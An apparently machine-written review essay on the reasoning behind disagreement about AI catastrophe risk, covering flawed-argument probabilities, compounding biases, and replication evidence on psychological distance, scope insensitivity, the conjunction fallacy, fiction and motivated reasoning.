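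In an essay summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to earlier technologies such as electricity and complain that both utopians and pessimists treat it as "akin to a separate species". Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, apply a theory of how innovations spread, in which somebody invents a method, others turn it into products, and people adopt the products and slowly adapt their lives and organisations to them. There is a big gap between models and products, and tests of a model don't show whether anyone will find the product useful. If AI spreads this way, its effects will probably arrive gradually.

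The word "normal" has caused some confusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they didn't mean adapting would be easy. They say the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology", but that this wouldn't have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that Narayanan seems to expect gradual progress, over a few decades, towards systems that could replace people in much of what they do. If so, calling the technology normal is misleading even if he is right about the speed.

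In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens says she thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have chosen the wrong question, though they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. She asks instead whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any other technology in history, and answers yes. The central complaint in *AI is not normal technology* is that "normal" doesn't follow from "gradual". That seems right, since farming took thousands of years to spread and still ended the way of life of nearly everyone on Earth. But speed matters for estimating risk, because more time gives people more chances to notice and correct a mistake.

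Anyone who rejects past technologies as a reference class needs another one, and some people choose the comparison with species that Narayanan and Kapoor dislike. Humans now control the fate of chimpanzees, and the usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds this argument suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI.

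Comparing AGI to electricity suggests that people will stay in charge, while the comparison with chimpanzees suggests that they may not. An insurer has enough cases to find out which comparison predicts better, but researchers don't, because AGI will arrive only once. Someone who thinks nothing in history is comparable has no past frequency to start from and has to return to arguments like Carlsmith's and Soares's.

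### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose that a scientific report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers should not simply adopt that number, because it is the probability of catastrophe only if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

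P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The report gives P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. Readers have to estimate the rest themselves. If they think there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the second term is one in a million. The first term is only about one in a billion, so their total should be roughly a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

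The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was flawed. He put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his day did not include radioactive decay, which heats the planet from inside. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test had the right theory but left one reaction out of their model, so they predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric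 ones.

Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up in New York State, some people worried that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, based on the fact that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the analysis's upper limit on the yearly risk.

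The safety argument turned out to have a flaw. If colliding particles did destroy planets, observers would remain only on planets that had been lucky, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Correcting for it, they concluded that the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, even lower than the original figure. The case supports the claim that experts miss flaws in important safety arguments, but it also shows that the conclusion of a flawed argument can still hold after the flaw is corrected.

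The Large Hadron Collider raised a similar worry about black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a safety analysis, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10^-40. No human argument is anywhere near reliable enough to support such a number. Ord and colleagues calculated that if people would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, with 6.5 billion lives at stake, the risk from a flawed argument must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had given a reason to think it was that low. The collider has since run for years without harm, but someone who had put the risk at one in 10,000 would have expected that too.

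"Probing the Improbable" praises how Giddings and Mangano argued that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not be dangerous. Their first argument is that the black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge that would make them stop inside the Earth and other bodies, and cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger from black holes stopping there. If this argument failed too, the survival of dense stars shows that any black holes would grow too slowly to matter. Each argument is meant to hold even if the one before it fails. If two arguments are independent and each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

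Independent arguments about AI are harder to find. Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about AI are heavily selected for being worried about it. If they all learned the arguments from one another, agreement among five of them may be little better evidence than the opinion of one.

The formula has the largest effect on extreme estimates. Suppose someone shares Thorstad's estimate of one in five million, but admits a 1% chance that her reasoning is badly flawed and would put the risk at 5% in that case. Her total should be about one in 2,000. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe, but admits a 5% chance that his argument is flawed and would say 20% if it were, should say 96%. Because the formula raises very small estimates and lowers very large ones, the objection that it makes every risk look bigger is a poor reason to dismiss Ord and colleagues.

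They say that the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%, but this assumes that a flaw is very unlikely. Arguments about AGI are much less secure than particle physics, and a reasonable person might think there is a 50% chance that her model is useless. If her model gives 5%, and she would estimate 20% without it, her overall estimate is 12.5%. Most of that comes from the 20% estimate, which she has probably spent much less time thinking about.

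Another objection is that applying the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% is enough to raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

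Some critics object that numerical estimates about AI are worthless because they don't come from statistics. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), AI differs from other fields only in degree here. The engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and people who manage risks routinely use contested expert estimates because they have to make decisions. That is a good reason to use rough estimates, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

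### How small biases add up

Imagine a couple who have fallen in love with a house. They ask whether they can afford it, but not whether another house would suit them better. They read the reassuring parts of the surveyor's report most closely, decide that the damp is minor, and by the weekend remember the garden better than the damp. Then they ask for advice from a sister who also loved the house. None of these lapses is serious, but together they might lead to an expensive mistake.

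Herd's 2026 essay divides thinking about complex questions in the same way. Bias can enter when people frame a question, select evidence, evaluate it and remember it, and when they rely on others whose views they share. Herd argues that the effects roughly multiply because each stage supplies the material for the next. If each of the five stages multiplies the odds of a belief by 1.2, together they multiply the odds by about 2.5. Someone who should be at 50%, or odds of one to one, ends up at 71%.

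Herd's own calculation uses eight multipliers, because he counts framing, selecting, evaluating and remembering once for a person's own bias and once for the bias of the people she trusts. He took some of the multipliers from laboratory studies but calls the ones for framing a "pure wild guess". The table shows his totals, which he rounds down.

| Kind of thinker | Multiplies the odds by | An accurate 50% becomes |
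|---|---|---|
| Very careful about all biases | 1.39 | 58% |
| Careful only in selecting evidence | 2.30 | 69% |
| Typical participant in a study | 6.60 | 86% |
| Makes no effort, in an echo chamber | 44.70 | 97% |

These totals depend on the biases mostly pushing in the same direction. If two of the five stages in the simpler example pushed the other way, they would cancel two of the other three, leaving a single multiplier of 1.2, and the person would end up at 55%. Herd mentions that memory could have this effect, because people sometimes remember the arguments against their view better than the arguments for it. If they remember the best opposing arguments, their memory will partly correct the other biases.

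The stages may also overlap. A woman's framing of a question may fully explain which articles she selects. Counting framing and selection separately would then count one distortion twice, and if all five stages were a single distortion, she would be at 55% again. To allow for imperfect correlation, Herd guesses a correlation of 0.7 and cuts the amount by which each total exceeds 1 by 30%. This rough discount doesn't settle whether the stages are separate.

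Even the individual multipliers are uncertain. Participants in studies chose nearly twice as many articles for their own view as against it, and Herd turns this into a multiplier of 1.9. But reading 19 articles on one side and 10 on the other could change the odds by almost any amount, depending on how convincing the articles are and whether the reader takes into account that they chose them. Herd stresses that his numbers are little more than guesses and invites readers to substitute their own. He does stand by the claim that biases compound to some extent, which is much easier to accept than the 86%.

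The bias Herd estimates is too small to account for the whole disagreement he wants to explain. Carlsmith originally put the probability of disaster at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and Soares puts it at 90% or higher, which is odds of at least 9 to 1. Soares's odds are therefore at least 171 times Carlsmith's. If two careful people started from the same evidence and were biased in opposite directions by Herd's factor of 2.3 each, their odds would differ by a factor of only about 5. Either Carlsmith and Soares are much more biased than Herd thinks careful people are, or most of the gap comes from something else, such as different evidence or background beliefs.

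Herd also describes a social effect that he left out of his totals. If Anna tells Ben and Clara what she thinks, and both move towards her view, someone who then listens to all three may count Anna's opinion three times. He suggests that people state two estimates, one from their own reasoning and one that takes other people's opinions into account. Others could then combine the first kind without counting anyone twice.

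Compounding doesn't depend on anything special about AI, as the house buyers show. But Herd favours the amplification explanation, and compounding would make even a slight increase in each bias matter. Over five stages, multiplying the odds by 1.1 at each stage raises a probability of 50% to 62%, while multiplying them by 1.3 raises it to 79%. Researchers could test whether the biases are stronger for AI by measuring the bias at each stage on AI and on an equally complex but dull subject.

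### When confidence is justified

Several readers who replied to Herd worried that he was telling everyone to be less confident. One said that a person can sometimes be reasonably confident even when well-meaning experts strongly disagree, if she understands the arguments on every side and can see where some of them fail. The reader agreed that this is rare, and that anyone who thinks she has managed it should be very suspicious but should not rule it out. Herd accepted this.

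Another reader pointed out that the goal is calibration, which would require some people to become more confident. Two others said this applied to them. One had scored as underconfident on a short calibration quiz, and the other had learned from a few months of making predictions online that he should be slightly more confident. Herd guessed that few people are like this, and neither example involved a question like the future of AI.

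A third reader thought some apparent bias is just efficiency. Someone who has examined a hundred arguments against her view and found them all weak has reason to expect little from the next one. That is fair if she examined them properly, but a biased person would also remember doing so.

Advice to be less confident is also hard to turn into a number. When the evidence on a yes-or-no question is balanced, it means moving towards 50%. But a person who gives AI a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and then comes to trust her reasoning less, has no obvious reason to move to 50%. Under the formula of Ord and colleagues, she should move towards the estimate she would have given without that reasoning. That estimate will be very different for people who compare AI to electricity and people who compare it to a new species.

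## Experiments on distance, numbers and stories

Researchers have tested the effects of distance, numbers, detail and fiction by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question. They often report the result as d, the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much answers vary within a group. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

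### Near and distant events

In construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, psychological distance is how remote an event seems in time, place, social relation or likelihood. According to the theory, people picture more distant events in more general terms. Someone whose friend is getting married next year thinks about love and well-dressed guests, but the day before the wedding she thinks about how to get there from her hotel. Many people see AGI as far off or unlikely, so if the theory is right, they should picture it vaguely. That vagueness would come from how people think about distant events in general rather than from anything peculiar to AI.

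In 1998 Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday things, either tomorrow or next year, and to choose between two descriptions of each. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". The next-year group chose more of the abstract descriptions (d = 0.92). If answers follow a bell curve, the average person in that group chose more abstract descriptions than about 82% of the tomorrow group. Hundreds of experiments followed on the theory that people think more abstractly about distant things, and a 2015 review found a medium-sized effect. But most of the experiments were small, with a median of 70 participants among those that measured abstractness directly.

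Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated the test in 78 laboratories with 11,775 mostly young participants from 27 countries and regions. Two of their four experiments closely copied earlier ones, and the other two extended the same method to social distance and likelihood. Positive values of d in the table support the theory.

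| What differed between the groups | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Time: acting tomorrow or next year | 0.92 (32 people) | 0.08 (2,941 people) |
| Place: a new home nearby or in a distant city | 0.55 (68 people) | 0.04 (2,973 people) |
| Person: somebody similar or dissimilar | No suitable original | −0.27 (2,926 people) |
| Likelihood: a friend with a 95% or a 5% chance of moving | No suitable original | 0.03 (2,936 people) |

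The results for place and likelihood were indistinguishable from zero, and the result for time was barely distinguishable from it. People imagining next year chose an abstract description an average of 0.32 more times out of 19. The social result was the opposite of what was predicted because the abstract descriptions also tended to sound nicer, and people preferred nicer descriptions of someone like themselves. When Calderon and colleagues corrected for this, the effect disappeared.

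The distant scenarios did feel more distant than the near ones. Each participant rated a scenario from one of the other experiments, and ratings of the two versions differed a lot, with d between 0.98 and 1.98. Questionnaire scores also change a lot when experimenters tell people to think abstractly. But the questionnaire measures only one kind of abstractness, whether people think about why someone does something or how.

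*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published reply, defends the theory and attributes the failure to inattentive participants, poor translations, and weak or confusing manipulations of distance. It also reports a new replication in which time did have an effect. Inattention is a reasonable concern, since 17% of the participants could not correctly say what they had just imagined. But when Calderon and colleagues excluded those people, the estimated effect of time stayed at 0.08.

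A smaller and more carefully controlled experiment found stronger support for the theory. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood had Californian students spend a minute imagining their lives either a day or a year from now, and excluded anyone who got the date wrong. Among the remaining 485 students, d was 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.46. The interval in the 78-laboratory project runs from just above zero to 0.16, so a true effect between 0.10 and 0.16 would fit both. Sánchez and colleagues also list earlier experiments that used the same questionnaire. Four of these, each with 26 to 68 participants, found effects above 0.5, while an unpublished one with 897 participants found a small effect in the opposite direction. We would expect this pattern if researchers mostly published their successes.

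Other attempts to repeat the theory's findings have mostly failed. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) tested for the effect of likelihood twice, with 115 and 120 people compared with 20 and 34 in the original experiments, and did not find it either time. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at the conference of a society for better methods in psychology, reported that 19 of 20 randomly selected studies failed to replicate, with 6,513 participants in total. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), a blog post by a critic of the field, had predicted that the 78-laboratory project would find a negligible effect size, below 0.2.

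Distance in time probably has only a small effect on how people describe everyday actions, and whether distance changes their conclusions is even less certain. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* describes two large experiments in which distance in time had no systematic effect on how people judged good and bad acts, and another in which social distance had the effect that the theory's supporters had reported. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* finds little evidence that campaigns can get people to act on climate change just by making it feel closer, though campaigners often suggest this. Making AI feel near will probably not do much on its own to improve people's judgement about it either.

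The theory never fit Carlsmith's experience well. Nuclear war and engineered plagues were also hypothetical, yet he could picture charred cities and body bags. He may have been unable to picture an AI catastrophe because nobody has photographed one, rather than because it seemed distant. The experiments did not test this possibility, since participants answered questions about painting rooms and locking doors.

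### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

To estimate the value of things nobody sells, economists sometimes ask people what they would pay for them. This method is called contingent valuation. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Exxon expected the government to base a claim for damages on such a survey, so it paid economists to test whether the method works.

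For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta malls what they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that a plan would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median in every group was $25. The result suited Exxon, though Desvousges later recalled that he had expected people to pay more to save more birds.

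The economist Carson (1997) reanalyzed the data in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*. He was not neutral either, because he had led the damage survey for the State of Alaska. The questionnaire had described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so shoppers who thought in percentages had little reason to give very different answers. A few enormous answers had also made the averages noisy. When Carson trimmed the extremes and fitted a line through the rest, the amount shoppers said they would pay rose from about $48 for a tiny share of the population to about $64 for 2% of it. He still conceded that the survey supports insensitivity, if a quick survey in a shopping mall counts as evidence.

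Schkade and Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. The median offers were $25, $30 and $50, so people did offer more for more birds, but only twice as much for a hundred times as many. Carson counted over 30 other tests that compared separate groups, and argued that insensitivity usually comes from badly designed surveys. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists on the bird study, wrote in 2010 that it was still difficult to find out whether people respond to scope. He pointed out that participants in these tests see only one number, whereas shoppers can compare a large packet with a small one.

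It is also unclear how much more people ought to pay. Carson notes that economic theory requires them to value more birds at least as highly as fewer, but not to offer a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many. Proportionality seems more compelling for human lives, because it would be hard to defend a government that would spend the same to save 2,000 people as to save 200,000.

Scope insensitivity in this sense affects how much people care about a disaster, not how likely they think it is. Someone could feel no worse about eight billion deaths than about eight million and still have well-calibrated estimates of how likely each is. Scope insensitivity might help explain why someone who accepts a 5% risk of catastrophe does nothing about it, but it can't explain why Carlsmith puts the risk at 5% and Soares puts it above 90%.

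### Everyone or nearly everyone

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because extinction would also prevent everything humanity might have gone on to do.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked about a thousand British adults a version of this question in which the catastrophe kills 80% of people instead of 99%. In the basic version, only about 23% of participants thought that going from 80% of people dying to 100% was worse than going from nobody dying to 80%.

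Anyone who counts only people alive today should give the majority's answer, because the first step kills four times as many people as the second. The answer therefore isn't scope insensitivity, although it looks like it. In a group that read about a catastrophe that sterilised people instead of killing them, the share who found extinction uniquely bad roughly doubled, to about 47%. It was about half when the researchers asked another group to remember the long-term consequences, and about 77% when they told a third that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future better than today's in every way. They found a similar pattern among Americans.

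Participants instructed to consider the long term were also told that survivors could rebuild and have a long future, and that extinction would rule this out. This may have reminded some of them of something they knew but had overlooked, and given others a new argument that they found persuasive. Neither ranking is plainly a mistake, because philosophers disagree about how much the lives of possible future people matter morally.

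Yudkowsky suspected that people think about extinction by different rules than other subjects. Without prompting, most participants gave extinction no special status, which fits his impression that people don't feel how bad it would be. But this study didn't test his more checkable claim that people drop their usual standards of evidence when thinking about the end of the world.

### Why an added cause can seem to raise the odds

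In their best-known experiments on detail, published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who was 31, single, outspoken and bright, had studied philosophy and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

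People make this mistake even when the question doesn't involve a human character. In another experiment, 125 students chose a sequence of colours to bet on and could win $25 if it turned up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it could not be more likely. But it looked more typical of a mostly green die, and 65% of the students bet on it. A coloured die isn't political or frightening and doesn't bring the *Terminator* to mind, so this result supports the general-limits explanation, at least for this error.

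How often people make the error depends on the wording. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the narrower group. When they were asked how many men out of a hundred fitted each description, the share fell to 25%. Later researchers have often reproduced the Linda result, but they disagree about how much of it comes from bad reasoning and how much from people taking "probable" to mean something like "plausible".

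The version closest to reasoning about AI used professional forecasters. At a conference in Istanbul in 1982, 115 of them estimated the probability of events in the following year. One group considered a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another considered a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The geometric mean of their estimates was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. Adding a cause more than tripled the estimate, even though an invasion was only one of the ways a break could happen.

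No forecaster had contradicted himself, since each saw only one version. Those who read about Poland, then under martial law, may have learned something useful if they had not considered that an invasion could lead to a break. They should then have raised their estimate of a break for any reason, and given the story about Poland a lower one. The same applies to a detailed scenario in which an AI company loses control of its models after a botched test. A reader may discover a danger she had missed and rightly become more worried about loss of control in general, but she would be mistaken to think the whole story likely because each event seems to follow naturally from the last.

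In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler reported an experiment in which such detail made one estimate more accurate and another less accurate. They asked Stanford students what percentage of deaths in the United States were due to various causes. The average estimate for natural causes as a whole was 58%, but the estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of over 90%. When the researchers divided unnatural causes in the same way, the total rose from 32% to 53%, much further from the truth. Listing specific causes had reminded people of possibilities they would otherwise have neglected, but this improved the estimate only if it had been too low to begin with.

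Reading Carlsmith's six steps as a continuous story may make the disaster at the end seem more believable than it would on its own, even to a reader who learns nothing new about AI.

### Films, stories and killer robots

Very few researchers have tested directly whether fiction changes what people think about AI. The usual example is *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact and Fiction?* (2018), a survey experiment by Young and Carpenter on fully autonomous weapons, or "killer robots". People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The researchers reminded some randomly chosen participants of these films before asking for their views. Among people who had seen many of the films, the reminder strengthened the link between watching them and opposing the weapons.

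Only the reminder was random, since participants had chosen for themselves which films to watch, and people who already distrust armed machines might enjoy films that portray them as dangerous. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that reminding people of a film can affect their answers, but not that years of watching such films made anyone more opposed to autonomous weapons. It also measured support for a policy, and a person can want to ban autonomous weapons without thinking that AI will cause human extinction, or vice versa.

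Very few experiments from 2024 to 2026 seem to have tested how films, stories or science-fiction imagery affect people's views of AI, and other researchers have not yet replicated any of their results. One large recent experiment tested the effects of news, rather than fiction, about extinction from AI. Most of the evidence about fiction so far comes from work on other subjects.

Some research supports Yudkowsky's doubt that people can simply disregard a film. Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio (2006) gave students short stories containing false statements about the world, then tested their general knowledge. The students repeated some of the errors, and warning them beforehand that the stories contained mistakes did not help. But the errors concerned small facts, such as the name of a capital city, which readers usually have no reason to doubt, whereas almost everyone who sees *The Terminator*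 knows that its war is made up.

Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) combined dozens of experiments on whether stories, true or invented, persuade people. On average, the correlation between reading or watching a story and holding the beliefs it promoted was 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. This effect is modest, but larger than most of the effects from construal level theory that have held up. Martina Mara and Markus Appel (2015) had some participants read a science-fiction story before they met a humanlike robot. These participants found the robot less eerie than those who had read a factual leaflet or nothing. The experiment had fewer than a hundred participants, but it suggests that science fiction doesn't always increase fear of machines.

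In a better test, researchers would randomly assign people to watch a film about hostile AI, a documentary making the same claims, or something unrelated. Several weeks later, they would ask participants about their attitudes and how likely they think particular outcomes are. Including the documentary would help separate the effect of a vivid story from the effect of its information. The researchers could also test Bostrom's good-story bias, which should raise estimates of open war more than estimates of a gradual loss of control, by asking about both.

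### From changed answers to experts' disagreements

Experiments like these can show that a feature changes people's answers. To tell the three explanations apart, an experiment would have to make the same change to a question about AI and to an equally complex question on a dull subject, and none of those described here did so. The conjunction fallacy occurs even with questions about dice, but it might still be larger for AI, as the amplification explanation predicts.

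Most participants were also students, shoppers or members of the public who had thought about the question for a few minutes. The forecasters in Istanbul were affected despite being professionals, but they too were answering a question they had just been given. Carlsmith and Soares have each considered AI from many angles over several years, so the effect of any one description may have worn off. Their disagreement is also much larger than the effect found in Istanbul. Soares's odds of disaster are at least 171 times Carlsmith's original odds, while adding an invasion of Poland to the scenario multiplied the forecasters' estimates by about 3.4. Even four independent effects of that size, all pushing in the same direction, would multiply the odds by only about 130.

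Even if an experiment found an effect on experts, it would not show which of them was wrong. Because the government records deaths by cause, Tversky and Koehler could tell that longer lists improved one estimate and worsened another. If a film raised someone's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe from 2% to 6%, an experimenter could measure the change exactly without knowing whether the new estimate was more accurate.

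## Experiments on motives and stakes

Experimenters can't see a person's motives, so they usually infer them from something visible, such as which party she votes for, and then look for signs that those motives affected her reasoning.

### How people treat unwelcome arguments

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments that looked for such signs, with 126 and 136 students from introductory politics courses at Stony Brook University. The students gave their opinions on gun control or affirmative action, then read four arguments for the policy and four against it and rated the strength of each. Taber and Lodge took the arguments from real campaign groups and political parties because they suspected that earlier experimenters had used arguments too bland to provoke a strong reaction. They asked the students to set their feelings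 aside and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

Students with strong opinions still rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. Students with weak opinions, or who knew little about politics, mostly did not. The computer also timed everyone without their knowledge. On average, students spent only a second or two longer on arguments against their side, a difference that may have been due to chance, but those with strong opinions or a lot of political knowledge spent 25 to 50% longer.

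In the second experiment, students also wrote down what they had thought about four of the arguments. They listed an average of 2.5 thoughts per argument. Unwelcome arguments prompted more thoughts than welcome ones, and nearly all of these were attacks. Knowledgeable students wrote more than the others and were more one-sided.

The experiments also tested which arguments people choose to read. Students saw a grid of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with its source, and could open eight. Knowledgeable students picked their own side 70 to 75% of the time. Those who opposed stricter gun control opened an average of six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from their opponents.

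This preference is usually weaker. In 2009 William Hart and colleagues combined dozens of experiments on how people choose information and found an odds ratio of 1.92 in favour of information that supported their existing views. If people with no preference would split their choices evenly, this ratio means that about 66% of choices favour the chooser's own view. People preferred opposing information when it would help them achieve a goal. A lawyer preparing for trial, for example, has good reason to read the other side's case first.

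Taber and Lodge's students all rated a balanced set of arguments on affirmative action, and afterwards the most knowledgeable third held opinions about 27% more extreme than before. This result is less secure than the others, because many earlier attempts to find such polarisation had failed. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later corrected false political claims on 52 issues for more than 10,000 people, and the corrections did not strengthen belief in the claims. People often rate arguments by whether they like the conclusion, but reading both sides seldom makes their opinions diverge further.

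### The same answers without a motive

Taber and Lodge saw that their students might have a defence, since someone who has thought carefully about gun control may be right to trust her own opinion over a paragraph from a lobby group. They accepted that, on this view, one could replace the word "bias" with "skepticism" throughout their article.

A small example shows how much this defence can explain. Two doctors, Maria and Tom, read a study reporting that a new drug works. Before reading it, Maria put the chance that the drug works at 80% and Tom put it at 20%. Both think that half of such studies are careful and report the truth 90% of the time, while the other half are careless and report it 50% of the time. Neither doctor has anything to gain from the drug.

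For Maria, the probability that a careful study would report that the drug works is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For a careless study, it is 0.5. So after reading the report, she should think there is a 0.74/(0.74 + 0.5) = 60% chance that the study was careful. The same calculation for Tom gives 0.26/(0.26 + 0.5) = 34%, so he should have a much lower opinion of the methods after reading the same report. Both still learn from the study, since her credence that the drug works should rise from 80% to 90% and his from 20% to 37%. An observer who knew only that Maria usually likes new drugs and Tom doesn't might accuse both of motivated reasoning.

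Andrew Little proved more generally that conclusions alone can't establish a motive. A Bayesian reasoner multiplies her earlier odds on a claim by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In a simple version of Little's model, a motivated reasoner also multiplies by a factor for how much she wants the claim to be true. Suppose Ruth would start at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, without a motive, but her wishes triple the odds. Paul has no motive but starts at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Evidence that doubles the odds takes both of them to 6 to 1, or 86%, and evidence that halves the odds takes both to 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

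Ruth and Paul will agree whatever evidence they see, because multiplying by three at the end gives the same answer as multiplying by three at the beginning. Asking Ruth for her opinion in advance doesn't help tell them apart if her wishes have already affected it, because she will say 75%, as Paul does. Little calls someone like Paul the "Fully Bayesian Equivalent" of someone like Ruth. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, an early version of the argument, argues that researchers therefore can't detect motivated reasoning by comparing how members of different parties respond to information, even if they measure several beliefs or follow people over time.

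An unmotivated person could have given the same answers, so the answers alone don't prove a motive, but this isn't meaningful evidence that the person had none. It also doesn't make the starting beliefs reasonable. As *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* points out, two equally intelligent people may start from different beliefs only because they happened to read different things and meet different people. To trust her own starting beliefs over the other's, each would have to assume that she was the luckier one.

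### Changing the motive and nothing else

To get around this problem, researchers can try to create or remove a motive without changing what people already know. In 2002 Erica Dawson and colleagues did this with a puzzle in which people test a rule by choosing which of four cards to turn over. Most people look for cards that fit the rule and neglect the one that could refute it. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* reports that about 15% of participants ordinarily chose the right cards, compared with about 50% of those led to believe that the rule meant they might die early.

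The unwelcome rule made people reason better. They could apparently already look for a counterexample, but mostly did so when they wanted to find one. Motives may not be the only explanation, though. A healthy 20-year-old has good reason to doubt that she will die young, and it is sensible to look hard for the mistake in a surprising claim. Although the experimenters assigned the threat, they can't rule out this explanation, because the threat also changed how plausible the rule was.

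Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto (2024) measured people's beliefs separately from their wishes. They asked people to rate the methods of scientific studies, and compared those who knew the results with those who didn't. People gave much lower ratings when the results conflicted with their politics and beliefs, and what they wanted to be true affected their ratings even after accounting for their prior beliefs. This is better evidence of motive than party membership alone, but it depends on measuring beliefs well. If a short scale captures someone's belief only roughly, some of the belief's effect will look like the effect of a wish.

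Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, avoided this problem by assigning loyalties at random. They gave American online workers a personality test, then falsely told them that they matched the character of a particular nation. Across two experiments with 1,411 people, participants needed less persuasion to accept information that suited their new identity. Because the identities were random, earlier knowledge couldn't explain the difference. The effect was small, but the motive was also weak, since participants had held their new loyalty for only a few minutes and their friends and careers didn't depend on it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* quotes Hubeny's hope that understanding exactly how motives work will help researchers develop remedies, of which there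 are currently few.

The economist Michael Thaler's experiments in *The Fake News Effect* (2020) drew on people's real loyalties. Participants guessed a number, such as a crime figure, that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying either that the true number was higher than their guess or that it was lower. The message came from a source that either always told the truth or always lied, and participants estimated the chance that the source was truthful.

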